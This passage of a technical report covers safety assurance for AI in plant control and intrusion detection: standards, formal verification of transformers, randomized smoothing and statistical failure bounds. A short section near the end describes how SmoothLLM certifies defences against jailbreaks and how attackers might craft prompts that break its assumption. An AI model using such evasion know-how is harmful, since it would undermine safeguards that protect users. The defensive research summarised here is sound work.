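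The conclusion therefore holds, but it is narrower than it seems. A partial specification still excludes the hazards it covers. A proof that the level never exceeds 100 percent rules out overflow from every cause in the world model, even combinations of events that no engineer considered individually. The objection shows that "verified not to overflow" does not imply "verified safe".

A useless system can also meet a partial specification. A model that always outputs "closed" never overflows the tank but lets it run dry. A detector that flags every flow misses no attacks but also flags all the legitimate traffic. Each prohibition therefore needs a matching requirement that the system still do its job.

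The remaining disagreement is about how much of the risk comes from hazards that somebody has named. Named hazards probably account for most of the risk from a tank, after decades of experience. They are likely to account for less of it with an intrusion detector, because attackers look for whatever the defenders left out. Car makers have a standard, ISO 21448, that explicitly covers "unknown unsafe scenarios", including accidents in which every component worked as designed. A proof cannot show how many such scenarios remain. The best evidence is usually a record of incidents and near misses, which takes years to collect.

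### What authorities ask for

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies applies directly to the valve. The agencies warn against using language models for safety decisions and say these models typically run in business systems, on data exported from the plant. They advise operators who use AI in a plant to set thresholds at which the process falls back to conventional automation or manual control, and to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Operators should also know how false positives compare with the base rate of true positives, as Axelsson argued for intrusion alarms. The agencies leave the thresholds to operators and note that current AI standards mostly suit ordinary office computing.

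Human oversight is a limited safeguard. The agencies warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. The Bureau of Indian Standards text adds that oversight can introduce new risks. Its example is a driver who doesn't see black ice, can't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

That text also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough to develop and review Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows which methods would be enough for Class III. According to the text, deep learning models will probably fall mostly into Class II or III. A general-purpose language model is probably in Class III today, while a small detector with certified decisions might qualify for Class II.

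A separate scale, from A to D, describes how the AI is used. If the float switch is the safety function, the model is outside that function but affects how often the switch has to act, which puts it at level C, the second lowest. Even at that level, there is no accepted set of requirements for Class III technology. The existing standards suffice for every class only at level D, where separation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function at all.

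These classes are being added to IEC 61508. The draft third edition of its first part, which BSI lists as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers Class I software, and Class II in combination with the planned specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, only the hardware can have a SIL, so a supplier could truthfully advertise SIL 3 hardware that runs a language model with no SIL. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the new edition. The third part of TS 22440, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

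In aviation, Pai expects regulators to require both a level of development rigour and a failure probability for learned components. The guidance available in 2025 did not explain how to derive a performance target for the model from that probability, so he worked out the sign detector's target himself. In clinical genetics, the points system already caps how much a predictor's score can contribute.

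The European Union's AI Act will set legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

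## Proving that a decision cannot change

If an intrusion detector labels a flow as an attack, it should still do so after the attacker pads the flow with a few extra bytes. Testing some padded versions can't prove that it will, because the attacker may choose a different one. A deterministic verifier uses the model's weights to try to prove that no input near a given example changes the decision.

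The property to prove is local robustness around an example $x_0$ that the model correctly assigns to class $c$. With $f_i(x)$ as the score for class $i$, the verifier needs the smallest lead that the correct class can have over its closest rival at any input within a distance $\epsilon$:

$$\delta = \min_{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \epsilon} \Big( f_c(x) - \max_{i \ne c} f_i(x) \Big).$$

If $\delta$ is positive, the decision cannot change. Finding $\delta$ exactly is NP-hard even for simple networks, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Most verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on $\delta$ instead. A positive bound proves that the decision cannot change, but a negative bound is inconclusive because either the model is fragile or the bound is too loose.

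### Intervals, lines and splits

Suppose a small network controls the valve, and $x$ is the sensor's error, rescaled to run from $-1$ to 1. The lead of "closed" over "open" is

$$m(x) = 0.5 - x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x),$$

where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. For negative $x$ the lead is $0.5 - x$, which is above 0.5. For positive $x$ the two terms cancel and the lead is exactly 0.5. "Closed" therefore always wins, and the question is whether a verifier can find that out.

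Interval propagation replaces every quantity with its lowest and highest possible values. Here $-x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ in $[0, 1]$, so the computed range for the lead is $[-0.5, 2.5]$. The proof fails because this range includes negative values. However, the lower bound requires $x = 1$ in one term and $x \le 0$ in the other, which can't both be true.

Linear relaxation keeps the terms as functions of $x$ and encloses each curved or bent function between straight lines. For any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge \alpha x$. With $\alpha = 1$, the lead is at least $0.5 - x + x = 0.5$, which proves the property. With $\alpha = 0$, the bound is $-0.5$ again, so whether the proof succeeds can depend on which line the verifier uses.

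Branch-and-bound splits the problem into pieces when the bounds are too loose. If the verifier had used $\alpha = 0$, it could have split the range at $x = 0$. The ReLU outputs 0 on the left and $x$ on the right, and the lead is at least 0.5 on both sides. But every undecided ReLU can double the number of pieces, so 30 of them could produce over a billion.

All three methods are sound, apart from the rounding problem that Szász and colleagues exploited. Intervals and linear relaxation are incomplete. Branch-and-bound is complete for ReLU networks if it has unlimited time, but in practice it returns "unknown" when it reaches its time limit.

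### Why attention is hard to bound

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through attention. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. It multiplies one token's query by another's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

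Most layers of simpler networks multiply uncertain quantities by fixed weights, which is a linear operation. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both are uncertain, so the product is not linear. Softmax then adds an exponential and a division. Each position's output also depends on the input at every other position, so if a verifier tracks all these links separately, the work grows with the square of the text's length. Shi and colleagues avoided much of this work by carrying bounds forwards through attention and backwards through the other layers. In one comparison on small models, this cut the time from 141 to 24 seconds with almost no loss of precision. But their sentences had at most 32 words, and a prompt with a single flow record is many times longer.

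Two tokens are enough to show how the bounds loosen. Suppose the first score $s_1$ lies in $[1, 2]$ and the second score $s_2$ in $[0, 1]$. The first weight is

$$w_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}.$$

The difference $s_1 - s_2$ lies between 0 and 2, so $w_1$ lies in $[0.50, 0.88]$ and $w_2$ in $[0.12, 0.50]$. If both values equal 1, the output is $w_1 + w_2$, which is always 1. A verifier that treats the weights as independent adds their lower bounds and their upper bounds, and gets $[0.62, 1.38]$. If the decision requires an output of at least 0.9, the verifier cannot confirm it, even though the true output meets the requirement. The verifier then uses this overly wide range as the input to the next layer, where the range widens further.

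A cruder verifier would also bound the numerator and denominator of the weight separately, which would allow $w_1$ to reach $e^2/(e + 1) \approx 1.99$, even though a weight cannot exceed 1.

### Restoring the lost constraint

One remedy is to describe uncertain quantities with shared unknowns. A zonotope is a set in which each quantity is a centre plus multiples of unknowns that range from $-1$ to 1. In the example, with a single unknown $a$,

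$$w_1 = 0.69 + 0.19a, \qquad w_2 = 0.31 - 0.19a.$$

When the verifier adds the weights, $a$ cancels and the sum is exactly 1.

Softmax is curved, so a zonotope can only approximate it, and the approximation usually adds a separate error to each weight. These errors don't cancel. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) describes richer sets that also contain explicit constraints. Existing tools need exponential time to extract bounds from such sets, so the paper uses a faster optimisation method.

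Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, add the missing constraint directly by requiring the weights to sum to 1. In their example, three tokens have weights in $[0.5, 0.7]$, $[0.3, 0.5]$ and $[0.2, 0.4]$, and the verifier must show that the first always gets the most attention. The intervals alone allow the first two to tie at 0.5. But the three lower ends already add up to 1, so under the constraint the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which rules out the tie.

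### From three layers to six

Shi and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers. They trained small models, with one to three layers, to tell positive from negative reviews. For each of ten correctly classified sentences, they computed how far the vector representing one word could provably move without changing the label. They also searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that changed the label. The table gives the average distances for Yelp reviews.

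| Layers | Proved with intervals | Proved with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Interval bounds were useless even for the shallowest models, and each added layer made them at least 300 times worse. Linear bounds did much better, but with three layers the radius they could certify was only 7 percent of the distance to the nearest word that changed the label. That distance hardly changed with depth, so the certified radius probably shrank mainly because the bounds loosened, rather than because the models became less robust. This is not certain, because a vector that matches no word might change the label at a shorter distance. Shi and colleagues also simplified the models' normalisation step to make verification easier, and judged large pretrained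 models such as BERT too hard to verify.

Much of the looseness comes from the products of queries and keys. If a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$ both lie between 0 and 1, the upper bound that Shi and colleagues used becomes $qk \le q$. When $q = 0.9$ and $k = 0.1$, this gives a bound of 0.9 for a product of 0.09. The alternative bound, $qk \le k$, gives 0.1. The smaller of the two is always at least as good as either, but it is made of two linear pieces, and a verifier that kept both pieces for every product would soon have too many to track.

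Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, noticed that this bend is a ReLU in disguise:

$$\min(q, k) = q - \mathrm{ReLU}(q - k) \le (1 - \alpha)\,q + \alpha k.$$

The right-hand side is again linear, and the bound is sound for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. One version of the method sets each $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 by a simple rule. The other adjusts all of them step by step, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

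In May 2026, Liu and colleagues reported tests on ten review classifiers with up to six layers, using 140 problems for each. On one-layer models, the new methods did about as well as the 2020 method. On six-layer models, the rule extended the provable distance by up to 1.8 times and the step-by-step search by up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers, the gain was up to 2.7 times. The search was much slower, averaging 974 seconds per problem on one six-layer model, compared with 11 for the older method. The tests measured distances rather than the share of sentences that are safe from a realistic change, so they do not give operators a usable success rate.

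A distance between word vectors is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002, typical of their tests, is 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token. A certificate for that radius therefore covers only the original text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a more meaningful region for each word, the smallest convex shape that contains the vectors of all its listed synonyms. If each of ten words has five options, a proof over these shapes would cover all 9.8 million combinations at once.

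### What verifiers could handle in 2026

An annual competition compares verifiers on the same problems. Each team chooses between rented machines of equal cost, some with graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound, solved 94 percent of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows some of its results.

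| Task | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
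| Classifying images with VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is not the only thing that affects how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is a large network without attention, and some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers had only two or three layers, but α,β-CROWN solved just 61.5 percent of their problems within the 100-second limit. Those problems were harder than average because they excluded images that a basic linear method could verify.

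Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this is weak evidence that it is better. The α,β-CROWN team, which set these problems, had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks.

A model with a billion parameters is about 13,000 times the size of the larger of these transformers. Zhang and colleagues have come closest to that scale, with checks on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. But beyond the first layer they estimate part of the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, so their certificates are not proofs. Encouragingly, they found no counterexamples to the certificates in 450 checks. On a version with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1 percent of cases and took about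 45 minutes for each. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9 percent of cases, so many of the uncertified cases may be robust too.

Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", and they check GPT-2 one layer at a time. Even a proof for the whole model would cover only its next token. That would be enough for a valve controller that answers in one word, but a longer answer would need a proof for each token.

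### Proofs from a model's internals

Another approach is to work out how a model computes its answers and use that knowledge to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. Their proofs give a lower bound on accuracy across all possible inputs.

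Suppose a model must output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. A program could run the model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. If the model works by giving most of its attention to the largest number and copying it, a proof can instead group the inputs by their largest number, their second largest and their last. For each group, a program computes the least attention that the largest number can receive, and the most that the remaining attention can shift the output towards a wrong answer. If the right answer still has the highest score in this worst case, the model is correct on every input in the group. There are at most about 262,000 groups, and adding up the inputs in the groups that pass gives a lower bound on how many inputs the model gets right.

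Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of building such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the model, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The proof had to assume the worst case for any part of a weight matrix that had no explanation, and these assumptions accumulated. That would be a much bigger problem in a model with dozens of layers. The task also has an exact right answer for every input, unlike deciding whether a flow is an attack.

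Researchers have proved more limited facts about larger models. Earlier work on GPT-2 had identified two attention heads, separate units within an attention layer, that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name. They proved that changes of up to 0.0005 in the word vectors could not alter one head's main target in any of the sentences. For the other head, they could prove this in only one sentence. Testing the heads on the original sentences alone would not have revealed this difference.

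Explanations of large models often describe a simpler replacement network rather than the model itself. Ladner and Althoff computed guaranteed limits on how far such replacements can differ from individual layers of GPT-2. Training one replacement with verification in mind lowered its limit by about 90 percent. Yet only two or three of the replacement's 20 most active features provably stayed among the most active when synonyms replaced words in the sentence, which is much too weak a basis for a proof of accuracy.

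### Would more computing power be enough?

There is a reasonable case that verification can be scaled up. Bound calculations consist largely of matrix multiplications, which suit the same hardware as training. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that the memory of a single processor limits standard tools, and adapts techniques from large-scale training to spread the work over several processors. Building verifiers is also getting easier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came second in a competition between verifiers with no incorrect answers.

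More memory would let a verifier load a larger model, but it would not make the bounds tighter. The bounds get looser as networks get deeper, and the number of splits can grow exponentially. Even on networks that researchers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5 percent of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Better mathematics could change this, as it did between 2020 and 2026, and AI systems may well find some of it.

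The more basic obstacle is that the property may be false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21 percent of cases. A perfect verifier would report those failures and could not certify the model. Training for robustness helps, but it can reduce accuracy. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel, classified 57 percent of ordinary test images correctly and was provably robust on only 35 percent.

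Smaller models may be a better answer for detectors and controllers. Current verification tools already solve all or nearly all of the competition's problems on small controllers and malware classifiers. A small neural network that takes numeric flow features as input would be a realistic target. It might not lose much accuracy either, since XGBoost matched a language model on its home network without reading any text.

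Each of the sentence classifiers has only 128 hidden units and reads 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the sentence. The proofs cover what the classifier does with those numbers, but not how the language model computes them. A property also counts as solved whether it is proved or refuted, and α,β-CROWN refuted 61 percent of the properties. Finally, a small controller cannot read manuals and logs, which was one of the main reasons to propose a language model.

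Variant classification needs a different property, because a single changed letter of DNA can cause disease, and a classifier that provably ignored every such change would be useless.

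## Randomized smoothing: guarantees from noisy copies

The verifiers available in 2026 cannot handle a language model with billions of parameters, but an operator can still get a certificate by changing how the system makes its decision. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. The vote changes only gradually as the input changes, so a program can certify the result without access to the model's weights. It also doesn't face the earlier problem that a black-box verifier may have to query every input, because a single exceptional input hardly affects the vote and the certificate is allowed a small chance of being wrong.

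### From votes to a radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) sets out the standard version of randomized smoothing. The input $x$ is a list of numbers and $f$ is the original model.

1. Make a few copies of $x$, add independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each copy, and run $f$ on all of them. Call the most common answer $c$.
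2. Make a larger, fresh batch of noisy copies and count how often $f$ answers $c$.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound $p$ on the probability that $f$ answers $c$ on a noisy copy. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound.
4. If $p$ is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise return $c$ with the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.977) \approx 2$.

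The formula comes from the case where a flat boundary divides the cloud of noisy copies around $x$, leaving a share $p$ on the side where $f$ answers $c$. The boundary is then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations from the centre. If the cloud moves straight towards it by less than that distance, more than half of the cloud is still on the $c$ side. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a given $p$, no other arrangement of answers makes the share for $c$ fall faster as the cloud moves. The formula therefore holds for every $f$, including a language model that samples its output, and $p$ alone cannot justify a larger radius.

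The guarantee covers only the majority vote, so an operator who certifies the vote but deploys the original model alone has no guarantee. Suppose the original model detects a certain attack except when the flow has exactly 1,300 bytes. An attacker who knows this can pad the flow to 1,300 bytes and evade the model. Hardly any noisy copies of that flow have exactly 1,300 bytes, so the majority vote is still "attack".

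The guarantee also holds only with a stated confidence. At 99.9 percent, each certificate has at most a one in a thousand chance of being false because of an unlucky draw of noise, so a million flows could produce up to 1,000 false certificates on average. The vote in daily use is also random, so Cohen and colleagues have their program abstain when the count is too close. They note that an attacker can force an abstention with a change slightly smaller than the radius. An intrusion detector should therefore treat an abstention as an alarm, which leads to more false alarms.

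### Noise only where the attacker can reach

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applied the method to the language models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to sort network flows into normal traffic and several kinds of attack. A program adds noise to a flow's numeric features and then writes them as text for the model, so the certificate covers the conversion to text as well as the model.

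Attackers control only some features of a flow. Li's companion paper, *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), divides the features into those an attacker sets directly, such as the number of bytes sent, those an attacker influences indirectly through sustained behaviour, such as connection rates, and those outside the attacker's control, such as the number of bytes that come back. Which group a feature belongs to depends on what the dataset records. For example, attackers choose the delays between their own packets, but an average delay over both directions also depends on the server.

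Li adds noise only to the features that an attacker can directly control. These are 14 of the 25 features in the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, 25 of 82 in HIKARI-2021 and 27 of 83 in RT-IoT2022. Adding noise to the other features could lose votes and would protect only against changes that the attacker cannot directly make.

Li used 20 copies to choose the answer and 200 to estimate its probability, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 99.9 percent confidence. If all 200 copies agree, the lower bound is the value of $p$ for which 200 agreements in a row would have a probability of 0.001:

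$$p = 0.001^{1/200} \approx 0.966, \qquad R \approx 0.25 \times 1.826 \approx 0.456.$$

This is the largest radius that 200 copies can give, however stable the model is. A radius of $4\sigma$ would take roughly 200,000 copies.

The assumed attacker can change each controllable feature by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale. If all 14 of these features in CIC-IDS-2018 change by the full amount, the flow moves a distance of $0.05\sqrt{14} \approx 0.187$. A guarantee over that distance requires $p \geq \Phi(0.187/0.25) \approx 0.773$, which takes about 173 of the 200 votes.

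### Training had to match the noise

Li's main measure is certified accuracy, the share of test flows that the vote both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. In the table, the first three columns of results use a radius of 0.05 and differ in how many noisy copies of each example Li added to the training data. The last column uses the radius that covers the whole attack budget, with four noisy copies per example for RT-IoT2022 and two for the other datasets.

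| Dataset and model | No noisy copies | Two | Four | Whole attack budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 21% | 76% | 61% | 69% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 14% | 68% | 74% | 55% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 33% | 82% | 88% | 65% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 57% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | – | 4% | 76% | 65% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | – | 10% | 69% | 65% |

Without noise in training, certified accuracy was between 14 and 57 percent, and three of the four results were no better than guessing. Training with two noisy copies raised it to between 68 and 100 percent on the first two datasets. The same method failed on RT-IoT2022, which contains traffic from many kinds of smart device. LLaMA3 abstained on 78 percent of flows there because no answer had a clear majority. Four noisy copies fixed this but reduced LLaMA3's result on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76 to 61 percent,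 so an operator would have to tune the training for each network.

For Li's LLaMA3 detector on CIC-IDS-2018, the choice of features mattered less than using the same ones in training and certification. The detector was trained with noise in only the 14 controllable features. When Li certified it with noise in all 25 features instead of those 14, certified accuracy fell from 76 to 4 percent and abstentions rose from 8 to 68 percent. A version trained with noise in all 25 reached 57 percent, so the mismatch caused most of the 72-point drop. On HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 did better with noise in every feature during both training and certification, at 99 percent against 82, even though that certificate covers more kinds of change.

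Li also took the models trained with noise in all features and certified them with noise in randomly chosen features, equal in number to those the attacker controls. Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, certified accuracy was 72 percent with random features and 70 percent with the controllable ones. The choice of features made little difference to the average score, but it determines what the certificate covers, and a certificate for 14 random features is of little use against an attacker who can change others.

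Small differences in these results mean little, because Li trained each model only once and tested at most 40 flows per class. Taking votes from 1,000 copies instead of 200 raised certified accuracy by only 1.2 points on average.

### What the certificate leaves out

An attacker who pads a flow with extra bytes also changes its byte rate, an indirectly controllable feature. Li's certificate assumes that every feature outside the controllable group stays the same, so it may not cover real padding. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) allows such linked features to be recalculated in its stress test, but does not assume that real packets could produce every altered record. Leaving out linked changes makes a certificate too weak, while including impossible records only makes it stricter than necessary.

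Packet flags are a bigger gap. Li's scaling gives each flag the value 0 or 1, so switching one moves the flow by a distance of 1. Attackers set flags directly, but with $\sigma = 0.25$ no certificate reaches beyond 0.456, so none covers switching even one flag. With $\sigma = 1$, the median radius for LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018 was 0.96, still slightly too short, and certified accuracy at radius 0.05 fell to 67 percent. Li leaves a certificate for mixed features to future work. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) addresses this kind of problem, where some parts of the input change in steps and others continuously.

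A certified decision can also be wrong. A detector moved to a new network can fail as badly as RoBERTa did and still certify every decision. Li tested the LLaMA3 detector trained on HIKARI-2021 on flows from CIC-IDS-2018, using only the three classes that the datasets share. It never abstained, but only a third of its certified decisions were right, which is no better than guessing.

Operators can also invalidate the certificate by discarding noisy copies that look unrealistic, or on which the model is unsure, and counting only the rest. Suppose a filter discards nine copies in ten, and 90 percent of the remaining copies get the answer "attack". Only 9 percent of all copies were kept and labelled "attack", but the formula would use 0.9. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) showed that this can produce false certificates, because the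 share of copies that the filter keeps changes as the input moves. In one of the paper's examples, the formula gives a radius of 0.19 when the decision changes at a distance of 0.10. Operators can safely count the discarded copies in the total, or replace each impossible value with the nearest possible one, as Li does.

### Deleting and replacing words

Gaussian noise works for flow records because they consist of numbers. It is not properly defined for the tokens of a log message or an operator's instruction, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. Smoothing methods for text therefore hide, replace or delete tokens at random.

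Hiding tokens gives the simplest guarantee. Suppose a program hides each token with probability $\beta$, and an attacker has changed $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$ the program hides all the changed tokens, and the original and altered texts then look the same to the model. In the worst case, every other copy of the altered text gets the wrong answer. If the right answer had probability $p$ on the original text, its probability on the altered text is therefore at least

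$$p - (1 - \beta^d).$$

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derive this bound and show that no method can improve on it from $p$ alone. With $p = 0.97$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the bound stays above one half for up to six changed tokens. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls below one half after a single change. The model must therefore answer correctly with most of the text missing. It could plausibly do so when classifying the tone of a long review, but not when whether to open a valve depends on one number in an instruction.

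The radii reported for large models are small. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect harmful requests, smoothed it by replacing tokens at random, and certified it against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41, but only against an attacker confined to a padded region at the end of the prompt. Neither certificate covers an attacker who can rewrite a whole sentence.

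Deleting tokens also protects against insertions, because a text with an extra word becomes identical to the original once the program deletes that word. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes every token with the same probability. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete a larger share of longer texts, which tend to remain classifiable after more deletions. On four text classification tasks, this increased the average number of edits the guarantee covers by more than 50 percent. They also report that the typical number of altered texts covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That is only four or five more edits for a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of about 50,000, since each additional substitution multiplies the number of possible texts by up to ten million.

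Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits only approximates the change in meaning. Replacing "rising" with "falling" in a report on the tank level is a single edit, and a controller whose output provably stayed the same would be dangerous. *CluCERT* (2025) instead replaces words with others of similar meaning. This substitution fits the intended property better, but earlier certificates for word substitution did not cover inserted or deleted words.

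Some guarantees for text depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM is a defence against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the prompt is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack stops working once enough of its characters have changed. Attackers have an incentive to look for prompts that break this assumption. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes it by letting a small fraction of the changed prompts still succeed. The guarantee then depends on an estimate of that fraction, and an estimate based on known attacks may not hold for a new one.

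### The cost of voting

Li's procedure takes 220 model runs per flow, which Li concludes is too slow for real-time use. An operator could certify known attacks in advance and use votes over fewer noisy copies on live traffic. In image tests by Cohen and colleagues, certifying one image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds, while voting with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image but abstained on 12 percent of images.

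Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a test that needs much less computation, and they tune its strictness on a sample of ordinary inputs. On images, this cut the total from 2,000 runs to 51, 50 of them for the vote itself. The share of images certified fell from 70 to 56 percent. The guarantee is also weaker, since it limits how often the test approves a decision that an attacker has changed, averaged over all inputs. They set this limit at 5 percent.

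That average works poorly for intrusion detection. If one flow in 10,000 is an attack, the detector could miss every attack and still stay far below a 5 percent limit over all traffic. An operator would have to tune the test on attack flows alone, and the guarantee would then hold only for attacks that, before the attacker alters them, resemble that sample.

Using a faster model may reduce computing time more than using a faster certification method. Li also smoothed XGBoost trained without noise, and its certified accuracy was 53 percent on CIC-IDS-2018, 67 percent on HIKARI-2021 and 74 percent on RT-IoT2022. On the first two datasets, it beat both language models when they were also trained without noise. At the speeds Atif and Ali measured, 220 runs of XGBoost take about 4 percent as long as a single run of RoBERTa, a far smaller model than LLaMA3-8B. Li did not train XGBoost with noise,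 so it is unclear whether it could match the language models' best results.

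## Bounding the probability of a bad output

Randomized smoothing turns a count of votes into a confidence bound, and then the bound into a radius. An operator can also use the first step alone to bound the probability that a model gives a bad output. This requires no noise and no change to the model, and it works for outputs of any length as long as a person or a program can judge them.

### From clean samples to an upper limit

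A tester can bound the probability $p$ of a bad output to one fixed prompt by running the model $n$ times and having a judge label each output as good or bad. If the runs are independent, the number of bad outputs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri and colleagues apply to language models, gives a lower and an upper limit for $p$. If the tester sees $x$ bad outputs, the upper limit $\bar p$ is the value at which $x$ or fewer would have a probability of only $\alpha/2$:

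$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k}\, \bar p^{\,k} (1-\bar p)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

The lower limit solves the matching equation for $x$ or more. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the confidence is 99 percent.

If all 1,000 samples are clean, the equation reduces to $(1-\bar p)^{1000} = 0.005$, and

$$\bar p = 1 - 0.005^{1/1000} \approx 0.0053.$$

The model could still give a bad output up to 0.53 percent of the time. Lowering this limit to one in a million takes about 5.3 million samples with no bad outputs, and one bad output among them would raise the limit to 1.4 in a million. The tester must choose the number of samples beforehand, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the limit too low.

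The only randomness here comes from sampling tokens, so the limit applies to one prompt and one set of sampling settings. As before, the true limit is higher if the judge misses bad outputs. To cover a population of prompts, the tester draws a new prompt from it for every run, and $p$ becomes the average failure rate over that population.

For the valve at a single reading, a program can read the probability of "open" directly from one run of the model, so sampling is unnecessary. Sampling is more useful for long outputs, which can be bad in too many ways to list.

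### Why testing alone cannot reach very low rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no realistic amount of testing can demonstrate the low failure rates such software needs. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A typical target for flight controls was one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that by testing a single system would take on the order of a billion failure-free hours, or more than 100,000 years.

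Littlewood and Strigini also argued that someone who knows only that a program has run for a year without failing should give it only about even odds of doing so for another year.

The argument has three premises: the target failure rate is far below one failure in any feasible number of tests, the tests resemble real use, and there is no other strong evidence. Butler and Finelli considered two ways to avoid its conclusion. One was extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, but this also needs too much data. The other was having several separately written programs vote. Their small failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the programs fail independently, and experiments had found that separate teams often write programs that fail on the same inputs.

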